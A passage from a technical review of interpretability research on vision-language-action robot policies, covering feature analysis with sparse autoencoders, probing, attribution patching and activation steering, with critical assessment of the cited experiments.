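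Measurements inside the model showed a smaller loss. Kachaev and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort ordinary photographs into 100 categories using OpenVLA's visual features. Accuracy fell from 79.88% to 77.48% after they fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 new demonstrations. OpenVLA had learned from robot data before the first measurement, so this drop covers only the later stage of training. They also plotted activations for the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" in two dimensions. The three groups were separate in Prismatic and overlapped in OpenVLA, although such plots can distort distances. Their attention maps are weaker evidence because they compare OpenVLA with Qwen2.5-VL, an unrelated model that may always have focused better on the named object.

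One remedy, which draws on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, adds a penalty during fine-tuning when the model's activations for image patches drift from those of a separate vision network whose weights stay fixed. With the penalty, the average success rate in five tests with changed objects, receptacles or instructions rose from 0.53 to 0.61, and the photograph classifier reached 82.13%, higher than before fine-tuning. The penalty worked best when applied to the middle layers. It did not restore performance on the traffic signs or the weather symbols, on which the model scored 0.28 and 0.27.

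### Why developers cannot simply freeze the backbone

Freezing inherited weights protects the knowledge in them, but robot policies trained this way performed poorly in two studies. When Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's vision networks during fine-tuning, its success rate was 5% or lower in every test. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a 0% success rate for a policy with a frozen backbone. *VLM4VLA* (2026) tested whether vision networks trained on photographs need adjusting only because simulated images look different. In its experiment, a vision-language model received extra training on control-related information from real images, with the vision network either frozen or trainable. The paper concluded that simulation was not the main reason the network needed retraining. Answering questions about a picture may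 require different visual information than moving a robot arm does, in which case some loss of the older representations may be hard to avoid.

In models with an action expert, training the expert can also disrupt the backbone. Training measures the error in the predicted movement and works backwards through the network, computing gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would reduce the error. The expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients contain little useful information, but they still pass into the backbone and alter it. Driess and colleagues think this is why π0 became worse at following instructions. When they told it to put a spoon in a bin, for example, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

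Knowledge insulation, their solution, lets the expert read the backbone's activations but blocks its gradients from reaching the backbone. The backbone learns separately, by predicting the same movements as action tokens, along with text from ordinary image-and-text data. The total loss is

L = L_tokens + α·L_flow

where L_tokens is the usual error in predicting the next token, L_flow is the expert's flow-matching error, and α sets their relative weight. L_flow changes only the expert. When the robot is running, it uses the expert, because action tokens are slow to generate: π0 can update its movements about ten times a second, compared with 1.3 times for models that output tokens. A survey of the field, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), describes the method as protection against both damaged knowledge and slower training.

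The term "insulated" is slightly misleading, since the backbone still learns from robot data. A researcher who examines it will probably find new structure for movement mixed with whatever remains from the original model.

### General features and memorised ones

Swann and colleagues studied trained policies and asked how many of the policies' features are general and how many respond only to one familiar scene and the movements that go with it.

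One study trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA and computed several statistics for each feature. Episode coverage is the share of recordings in which the feature is active at least once. The onset count is how often it switches on within a recording, averaged over the recordings in which it is active. Relative run length is how long it stays on each time, as a fraction of the recording. A general grasping feature should have high coverage, switch on at every grasp and switch off soon after. A feature specific to one kitchen should be active in few recordings and stay on for most of each one.

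Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand, half of them general and half memorised, and fitted a logistic regression. For LIBERO it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89·onsets + 1.80·coverage + 0.52·strength − 0.36·run length)

where strength is the feature's average peak activation and σ converts the sum into a probability. They then applied it to all active features in several layers of each language model.

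| Policy and recordings | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.55% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.37% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.19% |

The researchers also inspected 120 randomly chosen features and judged 95 of them (79%) to be interpretable, meaning that the feature's activity consistently matched an event or visual state that a person could identify. This doesn't contradict the table, because a feature for "the scene with the chessboard in this office" meets that standard as well as one for "closing the gripper" does. In text models, people often take an interpretable feature to be a general concept. In these robots, most interpretable features must be memorised ones, because there are too few general features to make up 79%.

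The exact percentages are less reliable than their order. The classifier correctly labelled all 30 LIBERO examples when each was held out of training, but Swann and colleagues had already excluded ambiguous features. They had also consulted the classifier's input statistics when assigning the labels, so the test is partly circular.

The formula can also misclassify general features as memorised when they switch on only once per recording or in few recordings. One LIBERO feature is active in 73% of recordings, always near the beginning, and seems to represent the arm's starting position. That is a general property, but because the feature switches on only once per recording, the formula gives it a 0.27 probability of being general. If it switched on twice, the probability would be 0.71. A DROID feature responds to grasping many kinds of lid, from metal pot lids to paper cup lids, but it counts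 as memorised because few DROID recordings involve a lid. Swann and colleagues acknowledge both cases and think they have undercounted general features.

The make-up of the dataset affects the results in another way, because LIBERO and DROID have separate classifiers. Take a feature with 50% coverage, 1.5 onsets per recording, and a strength and relative run length of 0.1 each. The LIBERO formula gives it a probability of 0.39 and the DROID formula 0.61, so it would count as memorised in one dataset and general in the other. Part of the gap between 97% and 89% could come from this. The SAEs themselves also learned from very different recordings, covering 10 tasks for OpenVLA and 1,545 for DROID, and an SAE that has seen ten tasks has little opportunity to learn anything broader. (The paper gives the OpenVLA model as one fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, but its recordings come from LIBERO-Goal.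 If that is right, "memorised" is an odd description of the result.)

The method also gives little weight to language. At each time step, Swann and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions. In π0.5, about 768 positions belong to images and only about 20 to the instruction, so a feature for a word would nearly vanish in the average. When they kept the words separate, they found one feature that was active on the nouns in the instruction and never on the images, though general features were still rare.

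Swann and colleagues think the general features are not left over from the original model. They trained an SAE on SigLIP, a vision network that had never seen robot data, and its features did not switch on and off with events such as grasps. But SigLIP only supplies the images to PaliGemma's language model, and the features in question come from the language model's layers. A better control would be PaliGemma before robot training, given the same recordings. Training a policy of the same design from random weights on images and movements would further separate the causes, since any feature found in both that policy and the robot-trained PaliGemma could not depend on learning from text.

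Swann and colleagues used the same classifier to measure the effect of knowledge insulation. In models fine-tuned on DROID without it, the median probability of a feature being general was between 0.179 and 0.190, depending on training length. With insulation it was 0.206. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is tiny and comes from a single insulated model. The π0.5 models in the table also had insulation, and the classifier still labelled about 90% or more of their features as memorised. Driess and colleagues' case for the method depends on how well robots follow instructions, and a policy might improve at that without having many more general features.

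### Objects, grasps and what happens next

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, collected 50 successful attempts by OpenVLA at LIBERO-Spatial tasks and labelled each moment with statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" and "the gripper is holding the bowl". They fitted linear probes to the language model's input and to the output of each of its 32 layers. The probes' accuracy was above 90% in most layers. Statements about objects did not become readable in earlier layers than statements about actions. The researchers had expected them to, as they would if the model first recognised the scene and then planned a movement. They sent the probes' output to DIARC, a rule-based control system that could check it for contradictions, such as a bowl being both on a plate and in a drawer.

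The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Lu and colleagues kept any statement that was true between 1% and 99% of the time and didn't balance the data. For a statement that is true 5% of the time, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. They also point out that the scenes hardly vary, since only two bowls change position between tasks and the destination is always the plate. A probe could do well by identifying the task, which Grant and colleagues' probes did with at least 97.7% accuracy by the eighth layer of a 32-layer policy. The lack of order between objects and actions may also come from this easy data.

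Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, set a harder task by asking whether the activations predict how the scene is about to change. If e_t is the average of the model's input vectors for the image at time t, the probe has to predict

Δe = e_(t+K) − e_t

from the activations at time t, where K is the number of steps ahead. Predicting the next image itself would be too easy, because it looks almost the same as the current one. Across the four LIBERO suites, the best probes reached an R² between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step ahead, where most of the change is noise, and between 0.52 and 0.67 for 30 steps. They did better than probes fitted to the input vectors alone, so OpenVLA's layers had made the coming change easier to read. The middle layers generally worked best, and more flexible probes were never significantly better than linear ones.

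Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model. A simpler explanation is that the probe reads the movement the policy is about to make. If the arm is about to move left, the next images will show it further left, and predicting this requires no knowledge of what would have happened if it had moved right. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because each scene is paired with only one course of action. They also averaged over all the image patches, so they couldn't edit the predicted change and observe the effect on the robot, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

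Their comparison of training stages is more informative. An early version of OpenVLA showed little sign of the same ability, and versions fine-tuned on LIBERO showed less of it than the main model. Broad robot training seems to make coming changes easier to predict from the model's activations, and narrow fine-tuning seems to partly reverse this. Similarly, Swann and colleagues found fewer general features in policies trained on less varied recordings. It would be useful to add Prismatic to the comparison because it has the same design as OpenVLA but has never controlled a robot. If its activations predicted the changes equally well, the ability would have to come from learning about images and text.

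## Do the tools for reading language models still work when the output is movement?

Probes transfer easily to robots, because fitting one requires only activations and labels. Most of the other tools rely on text, either to name a feature or to judge the effect of an intervention. For a robot, researchers need other ways to do both, and some methods that seem sound in theory fail once the robot has to move.

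### Naming a feature without words

The logit lens still produces a ranking of tokens on OpenVLA, but the ranking isn't helpful. The top-ranked token at a middle layer might be the action token for interval 140 of 256. OpenVLA uses the same 256 tokens for all seven movement values, so interval 140 may mean a small shift to the left or a small turn of the wrist, depending on which value comes next. π0.5's action expert has no output vocabulary, so the logit lens has no tokens to rank. A researcher can still look up the inputs that activate a feature most, but these are moments in a video, and someone has to watch them for each feature, as Swann and colleagues did.

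Jin and colleagues use events in the arm's movement instead of words. They find the events in recordings of rollouts without looking at the activations, so the events cannot be a by-product of the features they are supposed to explain.

First, an algorithm picks the fewest points on the gripper's path such that straight lines between them stay within a set distance of the path. These points, called keyframes, tend to mark where the arm changes course. A typical LIBERO rollout has about four, and one from the suite of long tasks has six or seven.

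Jin and colleagues then group similar keyframes from different rollouts of the same task. They describe each keyframe by five camera frames, the gripper's position, whether the gripper is open, and how much of the rollout has passed, with the most weight on the images. Position alone is not enough, because the gripper may close and later open in almost the same place. They drop any group that appears in fewer than half of a task's rollouts, which leaves 173 of 230 groups for OpenVLA and 172 of 200 for π0.5 across the four suites.

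They then score every SAE feature by how its activity changes around these events. The window runs from five steps before a keyframe to five steps after it, and there are three templates: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. The score for a template q is

s = max(0, Σ_δ q(δ)·z(t + δ)), with δ from −5 to 5

where z is the feature's activity and t the time of the keyframe. The values of q add up to zero, and their squares add up to one. Suppose that one feature is inactive until the gripper closes and then has an activity of 2. It scores 3.3 on the step-up template. A feature whose activity is always 2 scores 0, although it is more active on average. The final score averages over keyframes, rollouts and events, using the best-fitting template for each event in each rollout.

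To test a high-scoring feature, they remove it while the robot is running and measure the success rate. If z_i is the feature's activity and d_i its direction in the SAE's dictionary, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − z_i·d_i

This subtracts the one feature and keeps everything else, including whatever the SAE failed to capture.

The method shows when a feature is active more clearly than what it represents. For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues had Gemini, a vision-language model, describe each group of keyframes in a short phrase, but the phrases describe events and don't affect the scores. A feature that becomes active as the gripper closes might represent contact, the command to close, or an object filling the wrist camera's view. The method also misses events that leave the arm's path unchanged, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

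### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

An SAE reconstructs an activation only approximately, so Jin and colleagues also checked whether the robot could still work when they replaced the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction at every step of a rollout.

| Layer replaced | Variance explained | Success, unmodified | Success with SAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
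| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

The SAE at OpenVLA's 16th layer has the best reconstruction in the table, but the robot never succeeds with it. Variance explained is a poor guide to the robot's success because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, not by how much the output depends on it. If activations vary by about 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, an SAE that ignores the second direction still explains 99.99% of the variance. But if the second direction controls whether the gripper closes, the robot cannot pick anything up.

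OpenVLA's output format adds to the problem. At each step, the model makes seven choices, each from 256 intervals. If each movement value runs from −1 to 1, the intervals are 2/256 ≈ 0.0078 wide. If each choice were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would be right in 0.99⁷ ≈ 93% of steps. The chance of getting all 1,400 choices right in a 200-step rollout would be 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, or less than one in a million. For an even chance of an error-free rollout, each choice would have to be right 99.95% of the time.

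A wrong interval need not mean failure, though. The neighbouring interval differs by only 0.0078, and the policy can correct its course when it receives the next camera image. The assumption that errors are independent is also wrong, and it makes the calculation overestimate the robot's chances of recovering. According to Jin and colleagues, failed rollouts typically end in near-zero movements. Once the arm stops, the camera image stops changing, so the policy keeps making the same mistake. Fourteen small errors scattered over a rollout, the average the calculation predicts, would probably do less harm than this repeated mistake.

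Grant and colleagues provide better evidence that the output format matters, because they tested two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. In the original OpenVLA, inserting an SAE reduced success to 0% at every layer except the last, which agrees with Jin and colleagues' results. In OFT, the version that outputs continuous movements, they report 99.2% success with an SAE. That must be a favourable case, since the average over all layers and suites was 80%, compared with 95% for the unmodified model. OFT also predicts eight steps of movement in a single pass, whereas OpenVLA generates its tokens one at a time. Either this or the continuous output could explain why inserting an SAE harms OFT less.

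π0.5's high success rates are only informative at layers on which the policy depends. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 randomly chosen active features from the backbone's first layer, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 98% to 8%. The SAE at that layer must therefore preserve a good deal, because the robot still succeeds in 96.5% of rollouts with it. At layer 16, removing 16 features made no clear difference in any suite, so a high success rate there is weak evidence that the SAE is accurate. The action expert receives information from every layer of the backbone, and a change made after layer 16 can affect only what it receives from the final one.

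Success also depends on how many features the SAE may use at once. At layer 11 of π0.5's action expert, Grant and colleagues measured 27% success on LIBERO-Spatial with 32 active features and 93% with 128. The unmodified policy succeeded in 80% of the same 30 rollouts, so the 93% is partly luck. Researchers prefer few active features because they are easier to interpret, but using too few may omit information that the robot needs.

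### Averaging over positions

π0.5's action expert processes 50 positions at once, one for each movement in the chunk. An SAE can treat each position separately or treat only their average, which gives a single list of features per time step. With an averaged SAE, every position receives the same vector when the reconstruction goes back into the model. Grant and colleagues compared the two approaches on five models, including X-VLA, which has about 0.9 billion parameters, and SmolVLA, which has 450 million. The table gives success rates averaged over layers and LIBERO suites.

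| Model | Unmodified | Separate positions | Averaged | Temporal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 71.5% |
| OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 46.2% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| GR00T N1.5, action network | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% |

For π0.5, averaging removes the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. The SAE trained on averages still explained more than 95% of the variance, presumably the variance in those averages. The researchers suggest that activations in X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T hardly differ between positions, which would make averaging harmless. This doesn't explain why X-VLA does 45 percentage points worse when the positions are treated separately. The reason may be that averages are easier to reconstruct. In X-VLA's first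 layer, the SAE's relative error was 0.6% for averages and 1.0% for separate positions.

The temporal column gives results for a method from language-model research that trains an SAE to give neighbouring time steps similar features. In π0.5 it made neighbouring steps too similar. Their cosine similarity rose from 0.86 to 0.997, and the robot succeeded less often than with an ordinary SAE. Success also fell in the other four models. Two neighbouring moments may look alike even though the gripper has to be open in one and closed in the next. Grant and colleagues used only the published default strength, so a weaker version might do less damage.

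π0.5's backbone seems to tolerate averaging near its end. With averaged SAEs, success on LIBERO-Object was 0% at layers 0 to 12 but between 60% and 85% at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues infer that activations in the late layers vary little by position. Jin and colleagues' experiments suggest a simpler explanation, namely that changes to the last few layers barely reach the action expert. In their version of π0.5, the software discards the output of layer 17 altogether, so nothing done to it could affect the robot.

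The results also depend on how researchers write the SAE's output back into the model. The results in the table come from replacing the whole activation. Researchers can instead add only the change produced by an edit, as Jin and colleagues do when they remove a feature. With this method, success with averaged SAEs rose from 0% to 73% on OFT, from 2% to 82% on GR00T and from 3% to 100% on X-VLA, each in a single test condition. Grant and colleagues don't report this comparison for π0.5. They also don't explain why the starting values are far below the averages in the table for X-VLA (80%) and GR00T (83%).

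When an edit is small, this method passes on the original activation almost unchanged, so the robot can work even with a poor SAE. The improvement therefore does not show that the averaged SAEs captured what these models need. The method suits experiments that remove or strengthen a feature, but only full replacement tests how much an SAE has missed.

Even in X-VLA, averaging is harmful in the part of the model that processes the instruction. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, then added back the difference that the real instruction makes to the activations at each position. The robot completed the intended task in 50 of 90 rollouts. It completed the task in 54 when the activations first passed through an SAE that treated positions separately. With an averaged SAE and an averaged difference, it succeeded in only 2, about as many as with a random direction. Researchers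 therefore can't use the same method of training SAEs throughout a robot model, or across all robot models.

### Removing one feature at a time

Jin and colleagues used these SAEs to remove single features for entire rollouts. They compared features with high event scores to those with high average activity near events, those with high average activity over the whole task, and randomly chosen ones. They tested five features per group in OpenVLA's last layer and three per group at each of several layers in π0.5, running five rollouts per task for each feature.

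| Success after removing one feature | Unmodified | Event score | Activity near events | Activity over task | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.7–96.7% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

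In OpenVLA, the event scores identified features that affect performance. Removing one lowered performance by 19 percentage points on average, and three of the five features accounted for nearly all of the drop. The size of the edit can't be the main reason, because removing a feature changes the activation in proportion to the feature's activity, yet removing the most active features lowered performance by only 4 points.

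The effect may require removing a feature completely. In a later experiment with newly trained SAEs, Jin and colleagues reduced the top feature in OpenVLA to 60% of its normal activity. The policy's success rate was 72.5%, compared with 72.0% without the change.

Removing single features from π0.5's backbone made almost no difference, but removing 16 at once from its first layer was disastrous. Several features therefore probably carry overlapping information. Grant and colleagues found signs of the same redundancy elsewhere. Removing a feature linked to a concept had no effect on task success in 28% to 92% of the concept-task pairs they tried, depending on the model. A researcher who tests one feature at a time could easily conclude that an important layer is unimportant.

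In the action expert, by contrast, removing almost any highly active feature stops the robot, so the event scores have no chance to do better than simple averages. Jin and colleagues attribute this to general sensitivity rather than to features tied to particular events. In a follow-up on 12 tasks, using only starting positions from which the unmodified policy succeeded, removing a feature throughout the rollout reduced success to 0% on ten tasks and left it at 100% on two. When they removed the same features only for the last 30 steps before the expected completion, average success was 71%, compared with 17% for whole rollouts. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from errors that build up over time.

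They also tested whether a feature is specific to the task in which it scored highly. For each of 30 events, they suppressed the event's top feature, both in the task that contained the event and in a different task. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In π0.5's action expert, where they weakened the features instead of fully suppressing them to avoid a total collapse, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. Even the top feature for an event labeled "grasping the cream cheese" probably contributes to grasping or carrying in general.

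### Estimating the effect of a patch

Activation patching doesn't need readable features. Attribution patching, its cheaper substitute, rests on one formula:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted)·∇M

Here a_clean and a_corrupted are the activations at one place in the model for the two inputs, and ∇M is the gradient of the output measure M in the corrupted run. The gradient gives the change in M for a very small change in each activation. Multiplying it by the difference between the two activations assumes that M changes at the same rate all the way from one to the other. Estimating the effect at every place in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

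The assumption can fail badly even in a simple case. Suppose M = (a − 1)², where a is a single activation that is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean one. Patching raises M from 1 to 4, so its true effect is +3. The slope at 0 is −2, which gives an estimate of 3·(−2) = −6, twice the size of the true effect and with the wrong sign.

Wulff and Cangelosi compared attribution patching estimates with real patching in the action networks of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 time steps from LIBERO recordings, altered the instructions, and used the flow-matching error as M. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 for GR00T. For π0.5 it was 0.089, which is not distinguishable from zero. A researcher who relied on attribution patching to find the important layers would do well on GR00T but little better than guessing on π0.5, and could not tell from the estimates alone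 which model they were reliable for.

The worst errors in π0.5 came from instructions where the researchers had swapped a direction, such as "left" for "right". At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, at most 0.0013, while real patching had strongly negative effects. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251, so they are just part of the problem. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the approximation gets worse further from the output because more layers come in between. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because GR00T's action network has 32 layers and π0.5's has 18.

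Movement output alone does not explain the failure. Attribution patching is approximate in language models too, and GR00T produces movements by flow matching, just as π0.5 does. The comparison also covers only one step at a time, because Wulff and Cangelosi measured errors against recorded movements and did not run the robot.

Flow matching complicates real patching because each movement starts from random noise. In the earlier example, the noise was −0.4 and the action 0.6, so the expert had to predict a velocity of 1.0. If a researcher copies the expert's activations into a run that starts from noise of 0.3, the expert again predicts 1.0, and the movement ends at 1.3 instead of 0.6. Grant and colleagues met this problem when they transplanted activations between tasks. The transplant reproduced the original action exactly when they reused the original noise, but new noise led to errors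 of 2.18 and 3.73 in two trials, for an action of length only 1.03. They held the noise constant in their experiments on a physical arm but not in those in simulation. Copying activations doesn't cause this mismatch in language models, because the randomness they use to pick words enters after the network has finished its computation.

### What a valid test requires

A valid test has to confirm that the intervention reaches the part of the model that controls the robot. Robot software often bypasses the usual route through the network. SmolVLA's code, for example, calls the components of each layer directly, so an edit attached to the layer as a whole would change nothing. Grant and colleagues moved their edits to a component that the software does use. They also transplanted activations in ACT, a small policy without language, and its movements stayed bit-for-bit identical. The transplant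 had no route to the output, so this result doesn't show whether a transplant that reached the output would change ACT's movements. Without checking that an edit takes effect, a researcher could wrongly conclude that a feature is unimportant.

When an edit does reduce success, it needs to be compared with a random edit of the same size. Grant and colleagues replaced the activations in two layers of π0.5's action expert with random vectors of the same length. Success fell from 95% to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to 0% on LIBERO-Object. The random vectors contained no information about any task, so the failures show only that the expert is easy to disrupt. Grant and colleagues also trained linear probes that predicted movements with an R² of 97–98%, and rollouts failed when they deleted the probes' directions. They do not report deleting random directions for comparison, so these failures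 alone don't establish that the policy relies on those particular directions.

Jin and colleagues compared three changes of the same size at layer 17 of the action expert. Weakening the top SAE feature to 60% reduced success from 99% to 77%. The change along a principal component, one of the directions in which the activations vary most, reduced it to 79.5%, and the change along a random direction reduced it to 89%. The margins of error for the SAE feature and the principal component overlap. At this layer, the SAE found a direction that affects success more than a random one, but principal component analysis, a much simpler method, did about as well.

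Success rates also miss changes in how the robot carries out a task. Jin and colleagues removed features from OpenVLA and compared each rollout with an unmodified one from the same starting position. The gripper's path differed even when both rollouts succeeded. The average difference was 4.47 centimetres for features with high event scores and 1.84 centimetres for random features. Success rates can also hide the loss of an instruction, because a policy that can complete a task without the instruction may keep succeeding after an SAE has erased it. To test whether an SAE preserves the instruction, researchers need scenes in which different instructions require different movements.

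Finally, a result about a single feature should hold for more than one SAE. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points and matched their features by direction. Any two SAEs shared at most two of their top five features. Yet when they removed the top three features of each of three SAEs from π0.5's action expert, one at a time, average success on LIBERO-Goal fell by 67 to 89 points each time. The layer's sensitivity is therefore a stable property of the policy, but the individual features depend partly on how the SAE divided the activations.

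## Can internal features steer a robot or foresee its failures?

Removing a feature can show that a robot depends on it. Steering is harder because it has to produce a chosen change, such as a higher lift or a different grasp, while the robot still completes its task. Researchers have steered robots with some success, although the clearest features are often not the most useful. They have less evidence on whether the same features can be used to predict failures.

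### Three ways to change an activation

Häon and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, fix a chosen set S of neurons at one value α, whatever the input:

FFN′(x) = Σ_(i in S) α·w_i + Σ_(i not in S) f_i(x)·w_i

Swann and colleagues use the simplest form of steering, y + α·v, at every position, with the direction of one SAE feature as v.

Jin and colleagues multiply a feature's current activity z by α, where d is the feature's direction:

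h′ = h + (α − 1)·z·d

With this last formula, α = 1 leaves the activation unchanged, α = 0 removes the feature, and α = 1.5 makes the feature 50% stronger. If a grasping feature is inactive while the arm approaches an object, scaling it has no effect, but adding its direction to the activation still introduces the feature.

### Speed and height

Häon and colleagues picked neurons whose top-scoring words concerned fast or slow movement. They fixed 10 or 20 of them at strengths between 2 and 20 and ran OpenVLA on LIBERO's ten long tasks. On average, the gripper moved 27.73% further with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. They call the difference consistent, but its effect sizes range from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one setting the "fast" neurons apparently moved the arm slightly less than the "slow" ones. The 27.73% figure also compares two interventions with each other, so the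 "slow" neurons alone could account for the whole difference.

Trials on a physical UR5 arm suggest that internal features might steer a robot. The researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST on their own recordings, in which they had deliberately varied the height or speed of the movement without mentioning this in the instructions, and ran ten rollouts per condition. Steering with "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and steering with "slow" neurons gave the smallest movements. Both had more effect than adding the word to the instruction, while randomly chosen neurons made little difference. But "high" and "fast" neurons gave much the same movement as no intervention. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified policy's actions while the software recorded what the steered versions would have done, so the test shows that steering changes the predicted movement, but not that a robot can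 finish the task at the slower speed.

Two other groups have tried the method on π0.5. Jin and colleagues told a robot arm to approach some chips and activated neurons for either red or yellow. The arm did not consistently move towards that colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Buurmeijer and colleagues used the method to control how high the arm lifted an object. It kept the lift below 10 centimetres in about 74% of rollouts but never got the arm to lift the object above 20 centimetres. The UR5 showed the same asymmetry, since activating the neurons could make its movements lower but not higher. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast.

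### Features for stages of a task

Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with two features from the fifth layer of its backbone, trying each on three tasks. The first feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. When they added its direction throughout a rollout, the arm approached the object and hovered over it without picking it up. The second is normally active while the arm carries an object. Adding its direction made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one rollout the arm pushed a basket out of the way.

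Both results fit the researchers' labels for the features and suggest that these features represent the current stage of the task. When the carrying feature is switched on, the policy moves as if the object were already in the gripper.

This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that success barely changed when they removed single features from π0.5's backbone, including from its fifth layer. But removing a feature tests whether the policy needs it, and it may not, because other features can carry the same information. Those features don't cancel an added direction, so adding one can show whether the later layers respond to it.

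The two edits also differ in size. Suppose a feature has an activity of 0.5 during a grasp and zero otherwise. Removing it changes the activation by at most 0.5, and only during the grasp. Adding its direction with α = 10 changes the activation by 10 at every position and every step, including when the feature would normally be off. Adding a direction can therefore have a strong effect even if the direction is unnecessary for success. As with removal, random directions of the same length would be the right comparison.

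The choice of features also matters. Swann and colleagues steered two unusually general features, and they report that many other clean features had weak or unpredictable effects. One reason is that researchers name a feature by when it is active, which depends on the SAE's encoder, but they steer with the decoder's direction. A feature that is active whenever the gripper closes might be a by-product that has no effect on later layers. Swann and colleagues also suspect that the flow-matching process responds nonlinearly to changes, and they saw signs that even their chosen features were mixed with others.

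Timing is another difficulty, and a much more serious one for robots than for language models. "Golden Gate Claude" could mention the bridge almost anywhere in a reply and still produce readable text. But a robot has to grasp a cup before carrying it, so constantly steering it towards carrying ruins the task. Constant steering suits properties that can apply throughout a task, such as speed or height.

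### Raising a bowl

Jin and colleagues measured the maximum height to which π0.5 lifts a bowl before putting it down. On each of two LIBERO tasks, they scaled three features that their event scores had selected and three random ones, all from the fifth layer of the action expert. On each task, scaling one of these features made the robot lift the bowl higher at several strengths. At α = 1.5, the average lift rose by 6.1 centimetres on one task and 7.2 on the other, and the robot completed all 50 rollouts. However, the feature that produced the 6.1-centimetre rise was one of the random ones. The experiment shows that a single feature can change how a robot performs a task without making it fail, but the event scores were not much help in finding such features.

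A retest with different SAEs and features gave a smaller effect. The table shows results for one feature on the task of putting a bowl on the stove, with 30 new starting positions.

| Strength of the feature | Change in maximum lift | Successful rollouts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (removed) | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
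| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

When the researchers amplified the bowl feature by a factor of 1.5, the bowl rose 2.2 centimetres higher than when they amplified a random feature by the same factor, so the effect depends on the feature. On a second task, lifting a carton of milk, the chosen feature did no better than a random one. Amplifying the bowl feature also did not increase the lift when the robot received an unrelated instruction. The feature seems able to adjust a movement that the policy is already making, but not to start one.

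Halving the strength of this feature has no clear effect, but removing it stops the robot completely. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the strength in smaller steps on LIBERO's long tasks, where success rose from near zero to normal within a narrow range of strengths.

Feedback from the camera probably explains much of this. After a small disturbance, the next image shows the arm slightly off course and the policy corrects it, so the disturbance has little lasting effect. A larger disturbance takes the arm into situations that the training data did not cover, where the policy's corrections are unreliable. The risk accumulates with each step, so raising the chance of an unrecoverable mistake from 0.05% to 2% per step would reduce the success rate over 200 steps from about 90% to 2%.

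The right strength also varies by layer, and one that works at one layer may do nothing at another. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that later layers responded less to the same steering strength, partly, they think, because activations there are larger. With text, someone can raise the strength until the replies become strange and then lower it. On a physical arm, too much strength can cause large, sudden movements, so Jin and colleagues restricted the range for their hardware trials. In those trials, suppressing features in the action expert's last layer moved the arm further from the chips named in the instruction, but they could not reliably choose which colour it approached.

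### The smallest correction that satisfies a probe

Buurmeijer and colleagues avoid a fixed strength by letting a probe decide how large each push should be. They adapted the method from work on language models. A linear probe reads a property r = W·x + b from the average activation x over all positions. The researcher sets a range from r_min to r_max. If r is too high, the software adds

u = (r_max − r)·W / ‖W‖²

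to the activation at every position. If r is too low, it uses r_min instead, and if r is within the range it adds nothing. Suppose that W = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), so that the reading is 10, and the upper limit is 5. Then u = (5 − 10)·(3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation is (1.4, 0.2), and its reading is exactly 5. No smaller change would achieve this.

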